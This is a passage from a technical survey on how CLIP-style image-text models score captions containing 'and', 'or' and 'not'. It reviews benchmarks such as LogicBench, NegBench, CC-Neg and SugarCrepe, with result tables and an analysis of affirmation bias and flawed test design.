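This guards against a model that passes the half-truth test only because it scores short captions higher. Three captions can be ranked in six orders, so random scores would give 16.7%. The table shows results in per cent on the checked COCO comparisons with Qwen's foils. CS-CLIP is a version of CLIP that Kargi and colleagues fine-tuned on separate parts of captions.

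| Model | All | Noun phrase | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 18.9 | 26.0 | 11.8 |
| NegCLIP | 32.2 | 40.6 | 23.9 |
| CS-CLIP | 58.2 | 56.3 | 60.0 |

On this measure, CLIP is barely above the random rate overall and below it on relations. CLIP scores the anchor above the half-truth in 34.0% of comparisons, which is its accuracy. In 18.9% of all comparisons, it also scores the true addition above the anchor. In the other 15.1%, nearly half of those it gets right, adding a correct detail doesn't raise the score.

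One objection to both measures is that a model could score zero on them even if it always distinguished the true detail from the false one. This would happen if it always ranked the true longer caption first, the half-truth second and the anchor last. Such a model would do well at choosing between equally long captions, so the test is most relevant when a model has to compare descriptions of different lengths.

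The test also doesn't vary the word "and", so it can't show whether CLIP would score the caption differently with another connective. It shows only that a false part often doesn't lower a conjunction's score, as additive scoring predicts when the false part is plausible. One could rerun the noun-phrase comparisons with "and" replaced by "or", which would make the longer captions true. If a model handled both words, the addition should lower the score after "and" but not after "or".

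### LogicBench and "or"

The main source of scores for "or" is LogicBench, which Zhou and colleagues built to cover nine logical relations: conjunction, disjunction, negation, contrast ("but"), comparison ("faster than"), condition ("if"), causality ("because"), temporality ("before") and inclusion ("including"). It has 51,360 image-text pairs, with 20.15% for conjunction, 15.63% for negation and 13.36% for disjunction. The total is exactly four times the number of multiple-choice questions, so it appears to include wrong captions as well as right ones.

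For most of the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues used a grammar parser and a set of rules to find logical wording in existing human-written captions. They then instructed five language models to write versions of each caption that were fluent and similar in structure but logically wrong. Human experts reviewed the results. In the medical part, the language models also used radiology reports to write the correct options.

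The table gives the number of questions and the accuracy, in per cent, for each of the four domains. The human figures come from a random tenth of the benchmark. The right-hand column gives the best result among the twelve existing models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

| Domain | Questions | Chance | Humans | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Best existing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday images | 8,788 | 25 | 96.3 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 60.0 |
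| Web videos | 1,060 | 25 | 94.0 | 35.6 | 35.7 | 55.9 |
| Traffic accidents | 1,992 | 25 | 94.2 | 28.4 | 24.8 | 35.1 |
| Medicine | 1,000 | 20 | 87.0 | 16.5 | 12.8 | 26.2 |

The models score far below people throughout, and the larger CLIP does no better than the smaller one. These totals combine all nine relations, but Zhou and colleagues also break down the multiple-choice results by relation. The next table shows this breakdown for a selection of models. LaCLIP was trained on rewritten captions, TripletCLIP was trained with synthetic wrong captions and images, and NegFull comes from Alhamoud and colleagues' work on negation.

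| Model | "and" | "or" | "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 44.12 | 50.31 | 41.09 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 41.11 | 50.51 | 37.30 |
| LaCLIP | 41.71 | 55.40 | 37.91 |
| TripletCLIP (CC12M) | 61.66 | 30.55 | 37.53 |
| NegCLIP | 60.95 | 49.90 | 55.19 |
| NegFull | 70.30 | 50.92 | 44.12 |
| Average of eleven models | 49.26 | 46.28 | 41.47 |

Going by the averages, "and" is the easiest of the three connectives, "or" is slightly harder and "not" is the hardest. The order of "and" and "or" isn't reliable, though. Both versions of OpenAI's CLIP do better on "or" than on "and", by six and nine points. Two versions of TripletCLIP, at about 30%, pull the "or" average down, and without them it would be 50.0%, slightly above the 48.6% for "and". (The published averages leave out one of the twelve models, ILCLIP, which scores 36.68% on "and" and 33.71% on "or".)

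The models' scores vary less on "or" than on "and". Eight of the eleven models score between 49.9% and 55.4% on "or", while the same eight range from 38.7% to 70.3% on "and". NegCLIP and NegFull score much higher than CLIP on "and" but almost the same on "or". Even the four versions of LogicCLIP, which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on captions with logical errors, reach only 60% to 75% on "or", compared with 79% to 87% on "and".

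A score of 50% on "or" is hard to interpret. It is twice the chance rate, but a wrong caption may differ from the right one in more than the connective, so a model may be able to answer some questions just by recognising objects. Unclear questions may also have lowered the score. Zhou and colleagues report human scores by domain, not by relation, so we can't check whether people agree with the intended answers on "or".

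LogicBench's retrieval task has the same limits. As in other retrieval tests, the objects named in the caption alone can be enough to find the image. CLIP ViT-B/32 ranks the labelled image first for 27.2% of the "or" captions, 36.2% of the "and" captions and 30.4% of ordinary COCO captions.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at the text embeddings directly. They took one sentence about a family with a frisbee, sandwiches, a blanket and a dog, and generated 24 variations from templates for the nine relations. In a two-dimensional plot of CLIP's embeddings, the variations for conjunction, disjunction, causality, temporality and inclusion overlap, as one would expect if the nouns largely determine the embedding. The plot is only weak evidence, because the plotting method, t-SNE, distorts distances, and because a small difference between two captions can still decide which one scores higher.

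### Inclusive and exclusive "or"

The definition of disjunction that Zhou and colleagues use, choosing one option from several, suggests the exclusive reading, but their example captions are more varied. In "A cat is sleeping, or it's just napping", the "or" expresses doubt about how to describe a single cat. "You can have either tea or coffee" gives permission, and no photograph could make it true or false. Their list of typical keywords for disjunction also includes "neither...nor", which they list under negation too. In logic, "neither A nor B" denies both parts:

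$$\neg(A\lor B) = \neg A\land\neg B.$$

A score for this category therefore mixes several uses of "or", only some of which follow a truth table. This may be unavoidable with captions that people wrote while looking at an image. Someone who sees a man holding a pan has little reason to write "a spatula or a pan" unless they are unsure what the object is.

The same uncertainty affects their example of the man who holds both a spatula and a pan, where changing "and" to "or" raises CLIP's score by 0.46 on a scale that multiplies the cosine by 100. A position between the inclusive and exclusive readings is that the "or" caption is true but misleading. A listener who hears "or" usually infers "not both", because a speaker who knew that both were there would have said "and". On this view, the "or" caption could reasonably score lower than the "and" caption.

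Whichever reading is right, "and" describes this photograph more precisely, so the "and" caption should score at least as high. The rise of 0.46 is in the wrong direction, but it is tiny and comes from one photograph. The other examples in the same figure are better evidence that CLIP gives little weight to logical wording. Replacing "including the boy on the left" with "except the boy on the left" changes what the caption claims, and the score rises by 0.85. Across the four examples, edits to the logical wording move the score by 0.16 to 0.85 in either direction, while edits that include a wrong attribute lower it by 1.38 to 3.62.

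Other researchers have treated "or" differently. Brody expresses logical disjunction, which is inclusive, as "An image of either a cat or a dog", although many English speakers would take "either" to exclude an image with both animals. *Multimodal LLM-based Query Paraphrasing for Video Search* (2024) explicitly adopts the inclusive reading, splitting the query "people or cars moving on a dirt road" into three: one for people, one for cars, and one for people and cars together.

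Whether "or" is inclusive or exclusive matters because an additive scorer gives its highest score to an image containing both objects, which is correct only on the inclusive reading. A benchmark that doesn't specify the reading can't distinguish a model that handles "or" incorrectly from one that uses the other reading.

Language models have trouble with "or" even without images. *OrLog* (2026) tests searches for entities that meet several conditions, and compares language models that do all the reasoning themselves with a system that passes the logic to a separate program. The program makes almost no difference for "and" queries and the largest difference for simple "or" queries. The language models tended to treat "or" as "and", rejecting correct answers that didn't satisfy both conditions. Among models that take images, *LaViSA* (2026) finds that sentences with several objects joined by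 "or" are among the harder kinds of ambiguous sentence. Neither result is direct evidence about contrastive models, but together they suggest that the problem with "or" isn't limited to cosine scores.

### Splitting a query into parts

Another way to study a connective is to remove it from the query. A search system can encode "dog" and "bicycle" separately and combine the two lists of results by an explicit rule. If this works better than encoding the whole query as a single vector, that vector probably represented the connective badly.

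Wu and Ngo (2020) tried this on about 1.08 million video segments in *Interpretable Embedding for Ad-Hoc Video Search*. They compared two models that embed a query and a video separately: an earlier model called dual encoding and their own dual-task model. Their model can also predict which of 11,147 words apply to a video, so it can search with word detectors instead of embeddings. The table shows an estimate of average precision, which is 1 when every relevant video ranks above every irrelevant one.

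| Method | "and" queries | "or" queries |
|---|---|---|
| Dual encoding, whole query | 0.249 | 0.714 |
| Dual encoding, split query | 0.073 | 0.737 |
| Dual-task embedding, whole query | 0.260 | 0.686 |
| Dual-task embedding, split query | 0.089 | 0.775 |
| Dual-task word detectors, split query | 0.454 | 0.864 |

For both embedding models, splitting helps a little with "or" and reduces the score for "and" by about two thirds. The gain for "or" makes sense if the whole query works roughly like a sum, because a sum can rank a video that partly matches both words above one that matches a single word well. Suppose the query is "a dog or a bicycle", again with illustrative values. One video clearly shows a dog but no bicycle, and its matches are 0.27 and 0.18. Another shows a wolf and a motor scooter, and matches both words at 0.23. The sum puts the wrong video first, at 0.46 against 0.45. A rule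 that takes the higher of the two matches puts the dog first, at 0.27 against 0.23.

The loss for "and" has at least two possible causes. A sum is already a reasonable graded version of "and", so there is less to gain from splitting. The whole query can also describe how its parts belong together in one scene, and separate queries lose that information. But splitting doesn't always harm "and" queries, since the word detectors also work on split queries and give the best result in the table for both connectives. The outcome seems to depend on both the reliability of the separate scores and the rule that combines them.

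*Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) reports that image search with CLIP worked less well with all the keywords in one string than with a separate condition for each, because some words received much more weight than others. With separate conditions, an image with a very clear dog but no beach doesn't match a search for both. This runs contrary to the results from video search. The paper gives no measured comparison, so its observation doesn't outweigh those results, but it is a reason not to assume that they carry over to CLIP.

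The video results are limited. Wu and Ngo wrote only 15 queries, divided among "and", "or" and "not", so one or two queries could account for the gain on "or". Their models predate CLIP and were trained on a few hundred thousand captions. Part of their text encoder averages over the words of the query, which makes additive behaviour more likely.

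## What happens with "not"

Under additive scoring, when an image contains an object that the caption says is absent, the object raises the score instead of lowering it. Several large benchmarks test this directly, so the evidence on "not" is much better than the evidence on "or".

### What a caption can deny

A caption can negate the presence of an object, as in "no dog", but it can also negate an attribute, an action or a relation. In *Negation Through Affirmation*, Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026) sorted the 440 expressions in the NegRefCOCOg benchmark by what they negate. For each expression, the model has to pick the matching region from two image regions that show the same kind of object, so chance is 50%. The table gives the results for CLIP ViT-B/32.

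| What the caption denies | Example of the type | Expressions | CLIP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of an object | "a room with no chair" | 246 | 61.0 |
| Attribute or state | "a bird that is not fully visible" | 58 | 56.9 |
| Event | "a skier not looking at the camera" | 83 | 51.8 |
| Relation | "a fruit not in a bowl" | 22 | 45.5 |
| Other | | 31 | 61.3 |
| All | | 440 | 58.0 |

Among the four named types, only existence is clearly above chance, and not by much. The samples for the others are too small to show whether relations are harder than events (with 22 expressions, the sampling error is about 11 percentage points). We might still expect all three to be harder than existence, because a skier who isn't looking at the camera is still in the picture, so a model can't tell whether the caption is true just by finding the skier.

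Captions also differ in whether they name something that is in the image. "A dog but no cat" is a hybrid, because it affirms one thing and denies another, and a model can use the dog to find the right image. "No cat" names only the cat, which the right image doesn't contain.

Negation also has a scope, the part of the sentence it covers. "There is no red car" and "There is a car that is not red" both contain "car", "red" and a negation. Both are true of a street whose only car is blue, but only the first is true of an empty street. Most benchmarks use captions that negate whole objects, so they test scope only in a simple form, by changing which of two objects is negated.

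Finally, a denial can be true or false. In *Omni-NegCLIP*, Xu (2026) distinguishes presence-based negation, which denies something that is in the image, from absence-based negation, which denies something plausible that isn't there. The first is false and should score low, while the second is true and should score high. A model that gave every caption with "no" a lower score would therefore do well on presence-based negation and badly on absence-based negation.

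### VALSE, CREPE and CC-Neg

*VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021), a wider benchmark of linguistic abilities, includes an early test of negation. It turns the answers to "how many" questions about photographs into pairs such as "There are no animals shown" and "There are animals shown", and the model has to score the true sentence higher. After human checks, 505 of 534 pairs remained. The sentence with "no" was true in about half of them, so always favouring or avoiding "no" would not help.

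CLIP chose correctly in 66.9% of the pairs. That is only about five points better than GPT-1, a language model that reached 61.8% by picking the more probable sentence without seeing the images. The task is not too hard, since ViLBERT 12-in-1, which combines image and text inside the network and not just in a final dot product, reached 95.6%.

*CREPE* (Ma, Hong and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models handle negation worse as captions get longer. It built captions from 4 to 12 "atoms" (objects, attributes and relations) and made wrong versions by replacing an atom, swapping two atoms or inserting a negation. Retrieval got worse with length, often falling close to chance for the longest captions, whatever the size of the model or its training set.

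CREPE's negated captions are written in poor English. One reads "Street not has on side a tree", which a model could reject for its grammar alone. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues quote this caption in *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* (2024) to explain why they built a more fluent test, CC-Neg. They used a language model, PaLM 2, to split a web caption into a subject and the things said about it, pick one of those things at random and deny it. For example, "A woman walks her dog on the beach" becomes "A woman walks on the beach without her dog." CC-Neg contains 228,246 images, each with a true caption and a false, negated one.

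CLIP scored the true caption higher 66.4% of the time, where chance is again 50%. BLIP reached 63.5%, NegCLIP 62.7% and FLAVA 60.8%. Accuracy fell as captions mentioned more things. NegCLIP did better than CLIP on CREPE's negations but worse on these, which suggests that CREPE's clumsy wording had helped it. A larger CLIP makes little difference. Xu reports 65.7% for ViT-B/32 and 66.9% for ViT-L/14 on the part of CC-Neg held out from training.

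The negated caption in CC-Neg is always the false one, so a model could get a perfect score just by rejecting whichever caption contains "without". A score of 66% therefore looks even less impressive than it would on a balanced test like VALSE.

CLIP is still above chance on both, probably because the small shift from "not" that Alshehri and colleagues measured can be enough to tell two captions apart when they name the same things. Choosing between captions that name different things is harder.

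### How NegBench works

NegBench includes many such choices. It has about 79,000 examples in 18 task variations.

| Source | Retrieval examples | Multiple-choice examples |
|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 10,000 | 11,828 |
| VOC2007 photographs | none | 10,064 |
| MSR-VTT videos | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Synthetic images | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays | none | 3,657 |

The published sizes add up to 79,549, slightly more than the stated total of 79,239. Except for the X-rays, every example appears twice, once worded from a fixed template and once paraphrased by the language model LLaMA 3.1. This makes 14 task variations, and four X-ray tasks bring the number to 18.

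Each example needs something that is in the image and something that isn't. For COCO and VOC2007, Alhamoud and colleagues used the existing object labels. They counted which objects often appear together, then chose an absent object that usually accompanies the ones in the picture. This makes the denial natural, as when someone says that a dining table has no fork. For the videos, LLaMA 3.1 extracted the present and absent elements from the captions. These can be actions, as in the correct answer "The video shows people riding, not walking."

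The retrieval task adds the denial before or after an ordinary caption. The multiple-choice task groups questions by the template of the correct answer: affirmation ("includes A"), negation ("does not include B") or hybrid ("includes A but not B"). The three wrong options affirm something absent, deny something present, or do both.

For each pair of synthetic images, a language model generated a scene with two related objects, and Stable Diffusion drew it once with both and once with the second excluded. An object detector then checked the images. Some questions about these images offer four captions: a minibus and a bicycle, a minibus without a bicycle, a bicycle without a minibus, and neither a minibus nor a bicycle. Additive scoring gives all four the same score because they name the same two objects.

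### Searching with a denial

When the COCO captions also negate an object, recall@5 for OpenAI's CLIP falls by 6.8 points, from 54.8% to 48.0%. Two CLIP models trained on other web datasets, LAION-400M and DataComp, lose 7.7 and 7.6 points. The synthetic image collection contains a near-copy of the right image that includes the negated object. On this collection, NegCLIP loses 23.0 points, and CoN-CLIP, which Singh and colleagues fine-tuned on CC-Neg to handle negation, loses 18.0.

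These drops are more serious than their size suggests. The negated caption adds a true statement to the original caption, so a model that understood the statement should do at least as well as before. Pokhrel and colleagues show that the extra words instead hurt CLIP's retrieval. When they deleted the negated statement from each COCO caption and searched with what was left, recall@5 rose from 47.9% to 53.6%, close to the result for the original captions.

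Since the rest of the caption usually does most of the work in retrieval, the multiple-choice questions are more revealing.

### Multiple choice, by type of answer

The best result that Alhamoud and colleagues report in their main comparison is 39%, by OpenAI's CLIP on COCO, where chance is 25%. Most models are at chance or slightly above it. NegCLIP gets 28.6% on COCO, and on the videos CLIP gets 32.1%. (An appendix table gives quite different totals, including 16.3% for CLIP on COCO. Later reruns support the 39%: *HANCLIP* has 39.4% and Pokhrel and colleagues 39.3%.)

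The breakdown by question type suggests that CLIP's score of 39% doesn't reflect even a weak grasp of negation. On VOC2007, CLIP answers 82% of the affirmation questions correctly but only 3% of the negation questions, where random guessing would score about eight times higher. On COCO, where the three question types are roughly equally common, about 23 of CLIP's 39 points come from questions whose correct answer contains no negation.

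As a control, Pokhrel and colleagues gave CLIP the same questions but replaced each photograph with an unrelated one. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Correct answer | COCO: right photograph | COCO: unrelated photograph | VOC2007: right photograph | VOC2007: unrelated photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | 69.1 | 19.2 | 82.6 | 21.6 |
| Hybrid | 39.3 | 16.1 | 59.0 | 15.6 |
| Negation | 6.8 | 17.6 | 3.3 | 16.4 |
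| All | 39.3 | 17.7 | 38.7 | 16.7 |

With an unrelated photograph, CLIP's accuracy is somewhat below 25% on every question type, so the wording of the options already favours the wrong ones a little. The right photograph raises accuracy a great deal on affirmations and hybrids, but lowers it on negations, from 17.6% to 6.8% on COCO and from 16.4% to 3.3% on VOC2007. A model that ignored the photograph on negations would not show this fall, so CLIP's scores do respond to what is in the picture, but in the wrong direction.

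### Affirmation bias

Alhamoud and colleagues use the term "affirmation bias" for a model's tendency to treat a negated caption as if it were affirmative. A model with this bias gives "no dog" a high score for pictures of dogs. Singh and colleagues show the same bias in image search, where CLIP returns images of a class even when the query is "this is not a photo of a" followed by the class name.

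In NegBench, most CLIP models choose the negated options too often, even when the correct answer is an affirmation or a hybrid. For a picture of a dog, they choose "This image does not include a dog" because the caption mentions the dog. So the term "affirmation bias" can be misleading, as it doesn't mean that models prefer affirmative captions.

One of CLIP's errors shows how this produces scores below chance. The photograph contains a tennis racket and no car. The correct option is "A car is not included in this image", but CLIP chooses "No tennis racket is present in this image." Suppose the photograph's match is 0.25 with "a tennis racket" and 0.20 with "a car". The gap of 0.05 is assumed, but it is in line with the object replacements by Zhou and colleagues. We can then apply the average shifts from "not" that Alshehri and colleagues measured.

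| Caption | Match with the noun | Shift from "not" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tennis racket (false) | 0.250 | −0.017 | 0.233 |
| No car (true) | 0.200 | +0.008 | 0.208 |

Both shifts go in the right direction, but together they close only half of the gap between the nouns, so the false caption still scores 0.025 higher than the true one. The model would get the question right only if "not" moved the scores twice as far, or if the absent object matched the photograph almost as well as the present one.

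That also explains why the errors are so regular. In a negation question, any wrong option that names something in the image has this advantage, and CLIP will usually choose it. The better a model recognises objects, the larger the advantage, which may be why the right photograph lowers accuracy so much.

The same reasoning explains how the question types rank by accuracy. An affirmation question is easy for an additive scorer because the correct option names only things that are present. The correct option in a hybrid question names one present thing and one absent thing, so an additive scorer often gives it about the same score as an option that denies something present. CLIP's accuracy on hybrids falls between its accuracy on the other two types in both datasets.

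The bias doesn't explain why "not" shifts a model's embedding of a caption so little. Plots by Alhamoud and colleagues show that CLIP's embeddings of affirmed and denied captions overlap, but they don't show where in the model the difference is lost.

### Medical models

Radiologists routinely write down what a scan does not show, so one might expect medical models to handle "not" better. Alhamoud and colleagues tested two of them, BioMedCLIP and CONCH, on chest X-rays with two simple tasks. In the control task, the model chooses between two conditions, for example "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image shows Atelectasis" (a partial collapse of the lung). In the negation task, it chooses between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image does not show Lung Opacity".

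BioMedCLIP's accuracy was 15.8 points lower on the negation task than on the control task, and CONCH's was 33.2 points lower. Both captions in the negation task name the same condition, so an additive scorer would give them equal scores and be right half the time, even if it recognised lung opacity perfectly in the control task. Additive scoring therefore predicts a large drop for an otherwise good model.

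The experiment covers one condition, and CONCH is a model for tissue images, not X-rays, so the exact sizes of the drops are weak evidence about medical models in general. The failure is still serious, because the error turns a diagnosis into its opposite.

### Larger and newer encoders

Making the models larger does not fix the problem. Alhamoud and colleagues compared CLIP models with 86, 307 and 632 million parameters and found no improvement on the multiple-choice questions. The newer models SigLIP and AIMV2 didn't outperform the basic CLIP models either. But extra training on negated captions raised the small CLIP model's accuracy on COCO from 39% to 54%.

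Results for more recent encoders are similar. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, tested nine unmodified contrastive models, and the table shows eight of them. The CLIP models here were trained on the LAION-2B collection and are not OpenAI's originals. EVA-02 is another family of contrastive models. All figures are percentages.

| Model | COCO questions | VOC2007 questions | Recall@5, COCO | Recall@5 with a denial |
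|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 24.4 | 27.2 | 65.3 | 57.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 25.4 | 25.3 | 70.8 | 64.1 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 30.2 | 31.9 | 73.2 | 66.8 |
| EVA-02 ViT-L/14 | 31.5 | 31.9 | 70.9 | 65.5 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 28.8 | 31.1 | 72.3 | 65.0 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | 27.1 | 27.3 | 73.2 | 64.8 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 25.2 | 24.1 | 77.1 | 71.0 |
| SigLIP 2 So400m | 23.9 | 23.8 | 78.0 | 71.5 |

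Ordinary search improves by almost 13 points from the top row to the bottom, but accuracy on the questions doesn't improve. The largest SigLIP 2 is slightly below chance on both sets. A denial lowers every model's recall by five to nine points. Pokhrel and colleagues ran SigLIP and SigLIP 2 themselves and got nearly identical results on the questions. So as of late 2026, all of these encoders still fail on negation when used as released.

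Oddly, OpenAI's CLIP from 2021 beats all of them, at 39%. Size isn't the reason, since OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14 gets 38.0%. On COCO, Pokhrel and colleagues report that the LAION-2B version of ViT-B/32 gets 44.5% on affirmations, 14.9% on hybrids and 14.0% on negations. It does worse than OpenAI's model on affirmations and hybrids but better on negations. Its lower total may therefore reflect a stronger tendency to choose negated sentences, whatever the picture shows, rather than a poorer understanding of negation.

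Kim and colleagues also built COCO-Confusion, a retrieval test in which a model can't find the right images using only the part of the caption that isn't negated. For "A car is present but no traffic light", every image in the collection contains a car, and some also contain a traffic light. The model should rank the images without a traffic light first. In the example they show, the top five images for the largest SigLIP 2 model all contain a traffic light.

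Across the nine models, the mean average precision on such queries is between 61% and 63%, and larger models don't score higher. Kim and colleagues don't report the share of correct images in each collection, which is roughly what a random ranking would score. If half of the images were correct, a random ranking would get about 50% and the worst possible one about 31%, so 62% would be slightly better than chance. But the test limits the correct and confusing images to 50 each without requiring equal numbers. An object usually appears without a given companion more often than with it, so many collections probably contain more correct images than confusing ones. With 50 correct and 30 confusing images, a random ranking would score about 62%.

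## How the benchmarks can mislead

Other benchmarks, like COCO-Confusion, have scores that are hard to interpret. A model can gain points by spotting a wrong caption from its wording alone, and lose points when the benchmark counts a correct image as an error.

### Foils that a text-only model can spot

If a model can pick the right caption without the image, a high score doesn't show that it connects words with pictures. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, tested earlier benchmarks with two models that process only text. One, called Vera, rates how plausible a statement is, and the other rates its grammar. Each simply picks the caption it rates higher. The table compares them with the best of 17 CLIP models on seven of the ten tasks, in per cent. (VL-CheckList is a benchmark that replaces an object, attribute or relation in the caption.)

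| Task | Vera | Grammar model | Best CLIP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREPE, negation | 66.2 | 9.8 | 31.3 |
| CREPE, swap | 70.8 | 50.9 | 32.7 |
| ARO, relation | 61.7 | 59.6 | 53.9 |
| ARO, attribute | 82.6 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| ARO, COCO order | 59.8 | 74.3 | 44.9 |
| ARO, Flickr30k order | 63.5 | 76.3 | 52.5 |
| VL-CheckList, object | 82.5 | 58.0 | 87.9 |

A text-only model wins on nine of the ten tasks, all except VL-CheckList's objects. A model can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the picture. Something other than clumsy grammar seems to give away CREPE's negations, though, because the grammar model does very badly on them.

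CLIP evidently makes little use of these clues, since it scores below the text-only models, and its low scores are therefore still informative. The high scores of models trained on similar foils are more doubtful. Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with negated captions as wrong answers. It then rejected such captions 99.5% of the time, compared with 61.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the negated caption was always the wrong one, so the model only had to learn to reject captions containing "no" or "not". On three other kinds of foil, which lacked these clues, the two models' scores differed by about half a point at most.

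To remove the clues, Hsieh and colleagues built the benchmark SugarCrepe. ChatGPT wrote fluent, plausible foils, and people removed any that happened to be true of the image. Hsieh and colleagues then computed how much higher or lower Vera and the grammar model rated each correct caption than its foil, and discarded examples until positive and negative gaps were equally common. Both text-only models score about 50% on the 7,512 examples that remain.

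SugarCrepe contains no negated foils, so it doesn't test "not". Hsieh and colleagues left them out because they reasoned that "no" or "not" would reveal which caption was the foil. That problem arises only if the negated caption is always wrong, and VALSE avoids it by making "no" correct about half the time. SugarCrepe tests "and" only with foils that add a false object or attribute.

### What later audits found in SugarCrepe

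Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) examined 17 benchmarks in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*. They also tried other text-only models on SugarCrepe, including the language model LLaMA 2 and a captioning model that they trained and tested without images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Added object | Replaced object | Swapped objects | Average of seven types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
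| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 77.2 | 90.9 | 61.4 | 72.9 |
| LLaMA, total log-probability | 92.0 | 46.3 | 68.7 | 70.9 |
| LLaMA, log-probability per token | 16.3 | 43.2 | 65.9 | 52.5 |
| Captioner without images | 97.5 | 58.5 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, fine-tuned on COCO | 97.8 | 71.6 | 74.4 | 82.4 |

The two LLaMA rows show that caption length can give away the correct answer. Every extra token lowers the total log-probability, so the total favors the shorter caption, which is the correct one when the foil adds an object. The captioner does even better with per-token scores, so it can't be relying on length alone. People wrote the correct captions and ChatGPT wrote the foils, and Udandarao and colleagues argue that this difference is the underlying problem.

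Balancing the examples removed the clues only for the models used to balance them. The grammar model averages 52.7% on SugarCrepe, but two closely related models reach 67.8% and 68.5%, and the language model Flan-T5-XL reaches 79.5%.

CLIP's 77.2% on added objects also seems to conflict with the half-truth test, where a false noun phrase lowered CLIP's score only about half the time. Additive scoring can explain the difference without any change in how CLIP handles "and". Suppose a correct caption names $n$ concepts, each with match $a$, and any two concepts have cosine $\rho$. An added concept then raises the score only if its match is above

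$$\left(\sqrt{\frac{n(n+1)(1+n\rho)}{1+(n-1)\rho}}-n\right)a.$$

For $a=0.25$ and $\rho=0.8$, this threshold is 0.224 when the caption names one concept and 0.240 when it names three. Adding an absent object with a match of 0.23 therefore raises the score of the one-concept caption but lowers the score of the three-concept caption. SugarCrepe uses full captions, so its false additions are easier to reject.

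Two extensions of SugarCrepe address some of these problems. SugarCrepe++ adds a second correct caption in different words, so a model can't rely on wording alone. *BiVLC* (2024) adds images that match the foils, so it can test whether a model picks the right image for a caption as well as the right caption for an image. But *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that many improved models train on COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's images and captions.

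### One labelled image, many correct ones

Retrieval tests can mislead in a different way, by counting suitable images as wrong. The caption "The kitchen is clean and empty, with no person in sight" fits several COCO photographs, but NegBench counts only one as correct. Sammani and colleagues found that CLIP ranks that image first for 24% of NegBench's negated captions. When they had a multimodal model check CLIP's top image for each caption, it judged that about 40% of the images fitted.

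Recall can also rise for reasons unrelated to negation. When Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ordinary web captions, its recall@5 on negated captions rose from 48.0% to 54.5%. Adding negated captions to the training data raised it to 57.8%, so ordinary captions alone produced about two thirds of the improvement. They also lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice questions from 39.2% to 34.7%.

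Sammani and colleagues also show that a fine-tuned model can stop responding to the part of the query that isn't negated. For "a kitchen with no fridge", CoN-CLIP returns pictures of a toilet. These contain no fridge, so a test that checked only for the negated object would count them as successes.

Sammani and colleagues therefore ask their judge, the multimodal model Qwen3-VL, whether each retrieved image fits the rest of the query and, if it does, whether the forbidden object is present. The table shows the percentages for the top-ranked image on NegBench, with the largest judge. The right-hand column is the middle column divided by the left one.

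| Model | Fits the rest of the query | Also lacks the forbidden object | Share of fitting images that lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47.2 | 40.3 | 85 |
| CoN-CLIP | 47.2 | 41.6 | 88 |
| NegCLIP | 62.0 | 53.1 | 86 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on negated captions | 49.9 | 43.8 | 88 |

NegCLIP has a large lead because it is better at finding the right kind of scene. Among images that fit the scene, the four models score within three points of each other on the negated part.

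Even a score of 85% may not reflect any understanding of "no", since many images lack the forbidden object anyway. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, similarly notes that a model can ignore a negation and still satisfy it by chance. A useful control would be to remove the negation from each query, search again, and ask the judge whether the new images contain the same object. If 85% of them also lacked it, the negation would have made no difference to the score.

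The table also doesn't show CoN-CLIP's collapse, probably because NegBench's long captions contain many other clues. On SimpleNeg, a set of 900 short queries such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", CoN-CLIP's top image passes both questions 30.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% for CLIP.

### Can the judge be trusted?

The judge doesn't have to interpret a negation, because it is asked whether the object is there, not whether it is missing. It can still overlook a small object or see one that isn't there. If a share $v$ of the images contain the forbidden object, and the judge misses it with probability $m$ and wrongly reports it with probability $f$, the share that passes is

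$$(1-v)(1-f)+vm = (1-f)-v(1-f-m).$$

With $m=0.15$ and $f=0.03$, a true difference of 10 points between two models would appear as 8.2 points. The ranking stays the same if the judge makes errors at the same rates for every model. But it could change if one model tends to return images in which the forbidden object is small or half hidden, because the judge would miss more of that model's mistakes.

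Sammani and colleagues report no comparison between their judge models and human judgments. Their three judge models, which differ in size, give similar results, but all belong to the Qwen3-VL family and may share weaknesses. People could label a sample of each model's results to estimate $m$ and $f$.

Sammani and colleagues also built N-COCO, a test that needs no judge. It has ten queries, such as "a giraffe but not outdoors", each with ten generated images that satisfy it and ten that violate it. People reviewed every image. With only ten queries, however, the difference between CLIP's recall@1 of 0.60 and NegCLIP's 0.50 is a single query.

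### Option sets that steer the answer

Alhamoud and colleagues point out that 67% of NegBench's multiple-choice questions have no correct affirmative option. In these negation and hybrid questions, every purely affirmative caption names something absent from the image. In the negation questions, the only captions that name something visible are those that wrongly say it is absent. A model may choose these captions because they name a visible object, so choosing them often doesn't show that it prefers the word "no".

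The mix of questions also affects the total accuracy. If half the COCO questions were affirmations and the rest were split equally, the accuracies that Pokhrel and colleagues measured for each type would give CLIP a total of 46% instead of 39%. If only one tenth were affirmations, the total would be 28%.

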